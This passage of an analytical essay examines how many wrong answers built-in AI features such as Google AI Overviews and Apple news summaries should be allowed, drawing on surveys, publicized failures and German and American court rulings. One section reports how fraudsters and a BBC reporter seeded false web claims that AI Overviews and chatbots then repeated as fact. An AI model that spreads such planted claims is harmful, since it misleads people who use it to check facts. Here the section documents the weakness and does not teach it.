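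People also describe themselves as more careful than they seem to be. In the six-country survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often click the links. If "often" means at least half the time, they would open a link in roughly one in six AI answers. In Pew's browsing records, Americans clicked a cited source in only 1% of visits. Some respondents told the Reuters Institute that they double-check answers about health or politics. A company that relied on such statements to set its error limit for medical answers would probably greatly overestimate how often people check them.

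### Do people trust a tool more when they choose it?

The six-country survey measured trust in both built-in answers and separate AI tools, but the figures aren't comparable because the 50% who trusted AI search answers were a share of people who had seen one, while the 29% who trusted ChatGPT were a share of all respondents, including people who had never heard of it.

A later survey comes closer to separating people who choose AI from people who don't. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter on the same survey, reports that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Press Gazette (2026) reports that only 6% of people in the UK trusted chatbot answers, compared with about a fifth worldwide.

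Using a chatbot may build trust, but the Reuters Institute favors the explanation that people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them. Across countries, trust and use are more strongly correlated for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else. AI Overviews resemble social media because they reach many people who would never have opened a chatbot. Those people may want a lower error rate, but their distrust could also protect them from errors, since people who trusted chatbots less were more likely to look elsewhere in the chatbot experiment with six factual questions.

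Researchers could adapt the car survey to find out whether people want a stricter limit for built-in answers. They could tell half of the participants that an answer appeared automatically and the other half that they had opened an assistant, then ask both groups to rate how acceptable the same error rates are. Comparing the two groups' ratings would show how much stricter, if at all, people want the limit to be for answers they didn't choose.

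### Who would turn AI answers off

Verasight's *What people want from AI search summaries* asked 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025 what they would do "If Google let you turn AI summaries off".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Off for certain searches | 28.4% |
| Undecided | 25.3% |
| Always on | 24.6% |
| Always off | 21.6% |

Half the respondents would turn off at least some summaries, so there is demand for a control Google doesn't offer. But the most common answer was to turn them off only for some searches, which a single switch couldn't do. The survey had no question about which searches people had in mind. If they meant medical or financial ones, their answers would support stricter limits on those subjects more than a stricter limit for everything.

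YouGov asked 1,167 US adults in February 2025 whether AI summaries should be the default way for search engines to present results, and 21% said yes. Respondents could have taken this to mean replacing the links, so some people who like a summary above the links may have said no.

A public vote run by DuckDuckGo shows how much the result can vary. Weinberg introduced the vote in *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question* with "AI is everywhere. Did anyone give you a choice?" TechSpot reports that 90% voted against AI. Anyone could take part, and people who disliked AI had more reason to. The vote is therefore weak evidence of public opinion, but a company or campaigner could easily quote it beside Verasight's 21.6% as if the two measured the same thing.

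### Low trust and heavy use

People use AI answers far more than their stated trust might suggest. Morning Consult (2025) found in May that 58% of US adults regularly used AI summaries when searching, including 10% who said they never looked further. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a later Pew survey, in which 49% of adults used chatbots and 40% thought AI would harm society.

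Carl Hendy, a search consultant quoted by PPC Land, argues that heavy use of a default feature can't show that people prefer it. Starr's inference from behavior has the same weakness. Hendy traced the claims that users prefer AI in Search and found that they all came from Google. The Ipsos survey that Google commissioned covered AI tools in general, not whether people prefer AI answers to web results. Hendy proposes showing comparable people the same search with and without an AI answer. Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment came close to this, and removing overviews did not change satisfaction.

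Some people acted on their dislike. In the week after Google announced a larger role for AI in Search in May 2026, DuckDuckGo's US app installs rose by an average of 18.1%. DuckDuckGo had under 1% of the world search market in late 2024, so even a large rise in installs involves few of Google's users.

### Who gets the blame

Wrong answers can also damage trust in the sources they cite. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* summarizes BBC research on British audiences, published alongside the BBC and EBU's audit of assistants. People who noticed mistakes in AI summaries of the news blamed news organizations as well as AI developers. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarize accurately. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), EBU media director Jean Philip De Tender warns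 that people who don't know what to trust may end up trusting nothing.

Broadcasters have an interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, it affects the error limit in two ways, whether or not the reader chose the AI. Damage to a broadcaster's reputation adds to *h*, the harm to third parties, and so lowers the tolerable error rate even when readers lose nothing. The AI company also has less reason to fix a mistake if readers direct part of their anger at the broadcaster.

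### What people would have to give up

The limits people state can be far stricter than the risks they put up with. Half of the South Koreans in the car survey accepted a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 100,000 from human drivers. The actual risk was about eight times as high. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times the limit that half of participants accepted.

Participants read statistics on road deaths before they answered, so ignorance of the current risk doesn't explain this gap. Part of it may come from the scoring. The researchers counted "hard to accept" as a refusal, although people may tolerate, in HSE's sense, a risk they find hard to accept. The survey also didn't ask anyone to give up driving in return for more safety. Liu, Wang and Vincent add that people struggle to judge very small numbers.

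A further problem is that none of these surveys about search told people how often AI answers are wrong. Telling them would help, but the car survey suggests it wouldn't be enough. A survey that asks about a 1% limit should also tell people how many useful answers the company would have to withhold to meet it.

### Should public opinion set the limit?

The clearest dispute over this is about self-driving cars. The policy researchers Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for allowing them as soon as they are safer than the average human driver. They estimated that allowing cars that are only 10% safer, instead of waiting for ones that are 75% or 90% safer, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that the public overreacts to self-driving car crashes, so early accidents could put people off a technology that would save lives. But they concede that requiring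 the cars to be four to five times as safe could also lead to more deaths, and could keep the cars from getting the driving experience they need to become that safe.

A strict limit on errors in search answers could do similar harm. Suppose 10% of people get a wrong answer from the ordinary links, and 7% would get one from an AI answer. A limit of 2%, based on what the public demands of cars, would keep the AI answer off the page, and 30 more people in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer.

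The risk of a backlash is a weaker reason to accept that drawback in search, because people often don't discover that an answer was wrong, whereas a car crash is plain to see. Public opinion should count for more in setting the limit when people can't refuse the product, because they have little say unless the company or a regulator asks them.

Even then, a limit set at the average would differ from what many of the people surveyed wanted. In the Copenhagen hospital, the standard deviation of the limits for AI was 8.8 percentage points, larger than the average limit of 6.8%, so most of the staff probably wanted fewer errors than the average and a few would have allowed many more. Letting people turn off AI answers by subject would suit most of Verasight's respondents better than any single error limit. The quarter who weren't sure what they would do would still get the company's default setting.

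## Documented failures and what companies did about them

Google and Apple don't appear to have published an error limit for their AI features, but both have withdrawn answers after public complaints. Each withdrawal shows something the company would not tolerate, at least for a while. Inferring an error limit from these withdrawals has the same weakness as Starr's use of accident statistics, because a company may withdraw an answer that embarrasses it whether or not the answer is dangerous.

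### Rocks, glue and one in 7 million

In May 2024, soon after Google made AI Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States, people began sharing absurd answers on social media. One overview gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat, and another suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, traces the answer about eating rocks to a lack of serious pages on the question, which practically nobody had asked before. One of the few sites that addressed it belonged to a geological software company, which had republished satire. The overview linked to that page and repeated its claim, so the answer matched its source but was false. The advice to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum.

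Besides the year-long trial with volunteers, Google had tested overviews on typical queries and on a share of live searches, and had asked testers to try to make them fail. It concedes that none of this matched "having millions of people using the feature". An error rate measured among volunteers may not hold once everyone has the feature, which supports a stricter limit at launch.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had proved less helpful. It also tightened the conditions for showing overviews on health queries, and said it already aimed not to show them for hard news.

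Two estimates from BrightEdge, a search marketing firm, suggest that overviews also became rarer, but they differ on when the decline began. Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results* reports a fall from 27% of searches at launch to 11% in June. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* reports a fall from about 15% at first to under 7% by the end of June, starting in April, before the launch. If the second account is right, the bad answers can't explain the whole drop. The decline was temporary, and an audit in December 2025 found overviews on 51.5% of a broad sample of searches.

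Google has also relaxed its treatment of nonsensical queries. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that overviews now often appear when Google can't match a query to any page or takes it for a typing error. Telling someone that a query looks like a typo is harmless, but in 2024 Google said that nonsensical queries shouldn't show an overview at all, and that overviews contained only information backed up by top web results. Unusual searches still cause failures. MediaPost's *A Word That 'Broke' Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports how Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained a failure caused by a single word.

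Google reported in its 2024 post that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Violations are content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules. An overview that is off by a year on when Bob Marley's home became a museum doesn't break those rules. At the 9% error rate from Oumi's later test, 7 million overviews would include 630,000 wrong answers, and Google's figure could still be correct.

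The denominator is also unusual because it counts unique queries, so each wording counts once no matter how many people type it. If a million people typed the same question and all saw the same dangerous answer, that would count as one violation.

Google's figure of one in 7 million also includes only the violations it found. To establish such a low rate from a random sample, Google would have had to check about 21 million answers without finding a violation. It more likely counted violations that its monitoring caught or outsiders reported, which would leave out any that nobody noticed. In the 2026 health audit, at least 13% of overviews contained a claim that physicians had listed as inaccurate or potentially harmful. The choice of questions alone can't explain so large a gap, so Google probably either defines harm much more narrowly or misses most of the cases.

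Google's only statement about accuracy in the post is that overviews are "on par" with featured snippets, the passages it quotes from single web pages, and it gives no rate for either. Matching snippets may not be a high standard, because overviews and snippets often disagreed in the audit of pregnancy and baby care questions.

### Apple's false headlines

The best-known errors in Apple's notification summaries appeared while the feature was still opt-in. One setting turned on all of Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.1 and iPadOS 18.1 With Apple Intelligence* (2024), so someone who wanted the writing tools or the new Siri could get summaries too. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* says the summaries came on automatically for every app allowed to send alerts, although an early test version had asked users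 first.

In December, Apple's summary of three BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of killing the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive and in custody. The same feature summarized a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024), who writes about language models, understood that a small model running on the phone produced the summaries. If so, Apple may never see most of them, and it depends on readers and publishers to report mistakes. Willison concluded that nobody should give headlines to a language model without human review.

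The BBC complained, and Apple at first declined to comment. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked Apple to disable the feature. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reports that the BBC complained about two more alerts in early January 2025. One announced the winner of a darts championship before it ended, and the other made a false claim about the private life of the tennis player Rafael Nadal.

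Apple then replied that the features were still in testing and that an update would make clearer which text came from its AI. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* notes that the summaries were also optional. That is a reasonable answer to a reader who dislikes them, but it doesn't help Mangione or the BBC, whose logo appeared beside the false headline, because neither could switch the feature off on other people's phones.

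Ten days after promising clearer labels, Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps. According to iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4*, the category included YouTube, Disney+ and Apple's music app, none of which had featured in the complaints. Apple kept summaries for messages and social media, but put them in italics, warned that they could contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen.

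RSF wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, told the BBC that companies have no systematic way to guarantee this without human oversight. Error-free tests could not prove zero risk either, no matter how many were run, so RSF's condition amounts to a ban on automatic news summaries. It is still the only explicit limit anyone proposed in the dispute.

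The final version of the same update turned Apple Intelligence on by default, so the two changes reached users together.

| Version | Apple Intelligence | Summaries of news alerts |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.1 and 18.2, late 2024 | Off until the owner turned it on | Available once it was on |
| iOS 18.3, January 2025 | On by default | Unavailable |
| iOS 26, 2025 | On by default | Available again, with a choice during set-up |

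The publishers' complaints are enough to explain why Apple suspended its news summaries. 9to5Mac calls the suspension a key safeguard for turning the feature on by default, which could suggest that Apple tolerated false headlines among users who had opted in but not among everyone. But Apple said only that it was working on improvements, and it left summaries of private messages on for everyone, although iDrop News reports that these had been misleading too. If the move to a default had been the reason, Apple would have had grounds to suspend those as well.

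Apple restored news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and then in the public release. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), a screen after installation let people choose which categories of app to summarize. Only the news and entertainment category had a warning, in red, that summaries "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Each news summary also had a label naming Apple Intelligence as its source.

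Accounts conflict on whether news summaries were opt-in. iDownloadBlog expected them to be turned on by default with the rest of Apple Intelligence, whereas MacRumors and iDrop News describe a choice during set-up. These accounts could both be right if the set-up screen showed a box that was already ticked. If users had to tick it themselves, news summaries had become close to an opt-in feature within a system that is on by default, which is stricter than Apple's approach to message summaries.

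Apple said it had improved the summaries, but it doesn't appear to have published an error rate for either version. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported strange summaries again soon after the feature returned. The red warning at least identifies the kind of text that goes wrong. It also includes advice to verify the information, but doing so means reading the original alert, which uses up most of the time the summary saved.

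### Two searches about liver tests

In January 2026, the Guardian published examples of dangerous health advice in Google's AI Overviews. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which is the opposite of what they should do, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. Others gave normal ranges for liver tests that could lead seriously ill people to think they were healthy. Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice.

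Google then removed the overviews for some liver searches, according to Gregory (2026) in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) names two of these searches, for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and of "liver function tests", and confirms that neither still produced an overview. But slight rewordings of these searches could still bring one up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

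Removing answers phrase by phrase can't protect many people, because hardly any two people would write the same long question, and those in the later health audit averaged 44 words. Google said in 2024 that it didn't simply fix queries one by one and preferred updates that improved many at once. It may have made such updates to health answers without announcing them. It had not stopped answering health questions, since 96.4% of those in the audit still returned an overview in September 2026.

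The main error in the liver overviews was leaving out that normal values depend on a person's age, sex and ethnicity. Google wouldn't discuss individual removals, but a spokesperson said it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. The company therefore treats missing context as a reason to take an answer down, although such an answer would count as correct in most published error rates, including the 9% from Oumi's test.

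In a follow-up, the Guardian examined the warnings on health answers. Google says that AI Overviews tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the follow-up as carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that the company did not deny that its disclaimers are missing when the advice first appears, or that they sit below it in smaller, lighter type. Many readers will never reach them. A company that cites warnings as a reason to tolerate more errors should count only the warnings people see before they act.

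### A search that confirmed a false identity

Some AI errors are caused deliberately. In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged two men with defrauding women they had mostly met through dating apps. One allegedly posed as a professional football player and the other as his financial adviser. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026) reports losses of about $1.3 million among 26 identified victims, an average of $50,000 each. Neither man has been convicted.

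The supposed player had described himself as one on several social media sites. According to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, and because of his posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a genuine player. He also posted screenshots of an AI Overview that listed him as a member of the team.

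These women followed the advice in warnings about AI and checked, but the check failed because the search result drew on the same lies that had made them suspicious. Earlier estimates of how many wrong answers readers accept were based on the assumption that people use the web to check AI answers. When someone searches to test a claim they heard elsewhere, the AI overview becomes the check, and a mistake in it removes a doubt that was protecting them.

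Wrong AI answers might account for some of the $1.3 million, but nobody can say how much. The alleged fraud began in February 2022, more than two years before Google launched overviews for everyone. Prosecutors didn't mention AI in their announcement, which described faked bank balances, staged video calls and romantic relationships. The court document doesn't separate AI answers from ordinary results or count the women who saw either.

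Google's 2024 changes would not necessarily have prevented this. Google had restricted the use of posts by ordinary users in answers that could give misleading advice, and a statement about who plays for a football team isn't advice.

Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, showed how easy such manipulation is by publishing an article on a personal website that falsely described its author as a champion hot-dog eater. By the next day, Google's overviews, Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The BBC found similar tactics in use for medical supplements and retirement finance, and Google later tightened its spam rules. Because the built-in overviews failed the same test as the two chatbots that people choose to open, this weakness is no reason to set different error limits for them.

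### Withdrawal by subject and by phrase

In all three cases where a company withdrew answers, it acted after public criticism and chose what to withdraw by type of question or app.

| Case | What came first | What the company withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Ridicule on social media | Overviews for nonsensical queries and some other types |
| Apple, 2025 | Complaints from the BBC and others | Summaries for all news and entertainment apps |
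| Google, 2026 | A newspaper investigation | Overviews for particular liver searches |

In their public explanations, the companies did not cite an error rate that had risen too high, or one that must fall before the answers can return. Apple suspended far more than the complaints covered, while Google removed so little that users could get around the removal by rewording the question. A company that measured errors by subject could choose a response between these two, such as withholding all answers about the meaning of test results until a sample of them met a stated error limit.

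The companies may use such measurements privately. In 2024, Google restricted overviews for queries where they "were not proving to be as helpful", which suggests that it compares types of query. Hu and colleagues also found hidden overviews in the code of results pages. These were worse than the ones Google displayed, so some internal test was holding back bad answers before any journalist saw them. The publicly known failures are the ones that got past that test, and they reveal little about how strict it is.

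Publicity also seems to influence companies' responses more than the amount of harm does. The complaints about rocks, glue and false headlines concerned possible harm to readers or to a broadcaster's reputation. Only the alleged fraud case has a documented financial loss. Companies are right to act before anyone is hurt, but relying on publicity favors victims like the BBC, which has a press office and millions of readers. A plumber whom an AI overview falsely calls a fraudster has neither, and may have to go to court.

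### Failures without a denominator

A list of failures can't give an error rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many answers were right. It can't even rank two products. The number of failures that become public is roughly

answers shown × error rate × chance that a wrong answer gets publicity

A product that gives more answers can draw more news coverage of its errors even if it is more accurate. Suppose one wrong answer in a million reaches the news. A search engine that shows 1 billion answers a week with a 1% error rate would produce ten news stories a week, while an assistant that gives 10 million answers a week with a 10% error rate would produce one.

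Some kinds of mistakes are also more likely to be publicized than others. Anyone can see that people shouldn't eat rocks, and the BBC can easily recognize a false headline beside its logo. It took health specialists to recognize the faults in the liver answers, and hardly anyone would notice if a museum's opening date were a year off. Famous failures are therefore a poor guide to typical ones. They may even be less dangerous, because few readers believe an absurd answer.

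Google says that people shared a very large number of faked screenshots in May 2024, including invented answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression. It encouraged anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. Repeating a search is weak proof either way, because the same query can produce different answers seconds apart. Google was also changing the system at the time, so only its own records could settle what it had shown.

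A confirmed case still helps an auditor decide what to test. Based on the Guardian's examples, the auditor could test a few thousand questions about what medical results mean, which a general sample might barely include. If those answers were wrong much more often than the rest, that error rate would be a reason to withhold them.

### The benefits companies describe

A list of failures leaves out the correct answers, so this section also includes the benefits Google claims. Google said in a 2024 post that people with overviews are more satisfied, ask longer and more complex questions, and stay longer on the pages they open. Reid wrote that people are happier and search more than ever (*AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, 2025). In November 2026, she said that people "don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web" (Schwartz, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want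 AI*, 2026).

These are measures of use and satisfaction, and both can rise when people believe wrong answers. In Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, removing overviews didn't lower satisfaction. Overviews also cut visits to websites by more than a third in that experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Reid's remark that users want the web as well. However, people who got a good answer from the overview may not have needed to click.

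Apple describes a more modest benefit. Summaries let people scan their alerts for key details, for example in a busy group chat, and a related feature picks out urgent messages, such as one about collecting a child early from daycare. Summarizing forty group chat messages can save significant time, but a news alert is already a one-line summary of a story, so condensing it again saves only a second or two.

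This difference could justify what Apple did in January 2025, even without complaints. Suppose readers accept 90% of right summaries and 80% of wrong ones, and accepting a wrong one does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The tolerable error rate for a group chat is then 22%. For a news alert, suppose the benefit is half as large and the harm to the reader is the same, but each wrong summary also does the publisher damage worth 20 times the benefit of a correct chat summary. The tolerable rate falls to 1.9%. The weights are invented, but with them the limit for news is more than ten times stricter on the same phone, with the same model and default setting.

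## Courts and statutes: who answers for a wrong answer

Between September 2025 and June 2026, courts in five German cities ruled on AI answers alleged to be false or unlawful. None of the rulings depended on how often the AI is wrong.

### A scam that two publishers had nothing to do with

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the alleged scam and gave advice on how to respond. According to this answer and a similar one six days later, the publisher tricked customers into paid subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never happened and kept changing its name. The first overview also named a subsidiary.

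The AI had confused the two publishers with other companies. The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention either publisher.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. PPC Land reports that Google's email address for complaints referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same claims, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. On May 28, the court issued an interim injunction (case 26 O 869/26) banning most of the claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach and must pay 80% of the costs.

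### Why the overview counted as Google's own words

German law distinguishes between making a statement and helping people find one that someone else made. Ordinary search engines help people find statements, so they have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. LG München I decided that Google's AI overview made a statement of its own, because it answered the question in its own words and structure and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google chose to offer the AI and alone controls its algorithms, so it is responsible for the result even if it wasn't at fault.

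Google wanted the same protection for overviews as for links. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, grants search engines that protection because people couldn't use the internet without them and because a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence. The Munich judges replied that nobody needs an overview to use the internet, since the links already make the mass of information manageable. They accepted that many people may find overviews helpful. The judges compared overviews with ordinary links, as the definition of *b* does, but they considered only whether overviews were necessary and did not try to measure how useful they were.

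The judges also considered what Google can check. A search engine can't easily investigate whether a stranger's website is telling the truth, but Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on. Outside auditors have already automated such grounding checks, and one would probably have caught the invented connection between the companies. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this.

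Google also argued that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared overviews to newspaper front pages. German law holds a publisher liable for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An overview is also complete in itself, and the court found nothing in this one to suggest that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link. People rarely open the cited sources, according to the browsing records, which supports the court's reasoning.

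If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims, and a false claim about a small company is rarely obvious to an outsider.

### What a court counts as false

A company could lose in court even if its system supports every claim with a source, because the court's idea of an error differs from an auditor's. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about unwanted payment demands and poor service. An audit that checks claims against their sources might count a claim based on such reviews as supported. But because the claims could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and the court did not accept reviews by unknown customers as sufficient proof.

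The publishers also lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. They hadn't shown that this was false, and the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it was true. The second was that they sold subscriptions dishonestly. Neither overview said this, and the court won't ban an opinion that readers form for themselves. An overview that presents a conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate could similarly mislead people without saying anything that someone could sue over.

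### Google's reply and the appeal

Google said that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). It also said that overviews reflect what is on the web, and repeated that people can check for themselves (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*).

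The two publishers would have the same case even if 99.99% of overviews about companies were correct. Google had shown that the search now produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still issued the ban because Google had not signed a binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the claims again.

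The ban in effect sets an error limit of zero for those claims, although German law fines only breaches for which the company is at fault. Suppose an overview about the publishers earned Google one cent, and repeating a banned claim cost it the full €250,000. Showing the overview would lose money on average if the chance of a repeat exceeded 1 in 25 million. Google's cheapest solution would be to withhold overviews on the publishers' names, which wouldn't help other companies that the AI confuses with fraudsters.

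It is less clear whether Google is liable for a false statement before anyone complains about it. The court said Google might have to check a statement only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this issue may matter more to search companies than the question of whose words the overview contains. If liability begins with a complaint, Google can make any number of new mistakes as long as it corrects them promptly; otherwise, each mistake is unlawful from the moment it appears.

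No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Munich case can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, because appeals over interim injunctions end at the higher regional court in Germany.

### Four other German rulings

The other cases involved both built-in answers and chatbots that people chose to use.

| Court | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | AI Overview | No ban, but Google could be liable in principle |
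| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok, a chatbot | False claim banned |
| Hamm, May 2026 | Chatbot on a medical practice's website | False claims banned |
| Munich, May 2026 | AI Overview | Most of the claims banned |
| Berlin, June 2026 | AI Overview and AI Mode | No ban |

In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons objected to an AI overview about an operation, but the judges found that it wasn't false when read as a whole, PPC Land reports. That is compatible with the Munich ruling, in which the court expected people to read the overview but not its source pages. The Hamburg case concerned a false statement by Grok that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* points out that the courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich applied different laws but reached similar conclusions about who is responsible.

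The Hamm case concerned two doctors who run a cosmetic treatment business. Its chatbot falsely told visitors that the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The business argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained no such claims. But after a consumer group complained, the business had stopped the false answers by installing an instruction and a word filter. The court took this as proof that the business had controlled the chatbot all along. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision, in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about fares for bereaved passengers.

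The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and its ruling was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Vetrugno expects the Federal Court to consider on appeal who is responsible for what an AI says. But the court could easily rule on a business's claims about its own doctors without deciding whether a search engine's summary of other people's websites is the search engine's own statement.

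Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same feature. A perfume distributor had sued because Google's AI named cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) held that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google doesn't steer the content of the answers, because that depends on what others have published. The Munich judges had treated Google's control of the algorithms as a reason to hold it responsible.

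The rulings conflict partly because the courts faced different legal questions. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google had used the brand names in its own advertising, which is narrower than whether it had made a statement. The facts also differed, because websites did compare the perfumes, whereas no linked page had connected the Munich publishers to the scams. But the courts also disagree about how ordinary people understand an overview, which an experiment could test. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every AI answer as the company's own statement would encourage the company to suppress too much. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* considers the central question far from settled.

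The Berlin court treated AI Overviews, which appear automatically, the same as AI Mode, which users open themselves. The results in the other cases don't depend on whether the user chose to use the AI either. That makes sense where the victim is a third party, who never agreed to the risk from either kind of product. The Munich argument from necessity doesn't help assistants either, since people can use the internet without a chatbot.

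### American lawsuits over false answers

PPC Land describes two American suits against Google. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in March 2025 because Google's AI had invented a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued for $15 million in October 2025 over other false claims. Neither suit appears to have reached a final ruling on Google's liability. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Google defeated the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske in September, but those cases concerned competition and lost traffic, not false answers.

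An earlier case over ChatGPT shows how an American court might treat an assistant that someone chose to open. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT got a false answer that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had reason to doubt the answer and never believed it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and noted the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users.

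The same reasoning could make it easier to sue over built-in answers, because someone who reads an overview may have seen no prominent warning and may have no reason to doubt it. The outcome would depend on what readers knew and believed, so a company that put clear warnings on its overviews might be treated like OpenAI, while one that hid the warnings in its assistant might not. The Munich judges gave much less weight to what readers know about AI in general.

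Microsoft's Bing confused Jeffery Battle, a businessman and aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. In 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's user terms, so there was no public ruling on whether the answer was unlawful. People who accept a product's terms can therefore be bound by them even when their complaint is about what other users read.

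American companies may have another defense in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own AI writes. The question resembles the one that divided the courts in Munich and Berlin, but a company that won on it could escape a claim for damages altogether.

### Mushrooms, horseradish and flight charts

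Defamation law helps people described in an answer. A reader injured by following bad advice might turn to product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless. But courts have usually refused to treat information as a product.

The two plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, partly because the threat of liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

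The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone* (C-65/20) in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. One reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the advice was a service, separate from the printed paper, so the newspaper was not a defective product. It left open claims under other rules, such as negligence.

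American courts made an exception for flight charts. In a 1981 case about a crash near Las Vegas, an appeals court treated a chart as a defective product because it showed two views that appeared to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In 1985, the court upheld liability for another chart, which accurately reproduced a dangerous landing procedure designed by the government. An AI answer that matched its source this closely would be called grounded, but the court still treated the chart as defective.

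The court in *Winter* compared a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It said software that fails to work as designed might also count as a product. An overview that gives a dose of medicine is much like a chart, because the reader can act on it directly. One that explains the causes of a war is closer to a book. On this view, the same feature could be a product for some questions and not for others.

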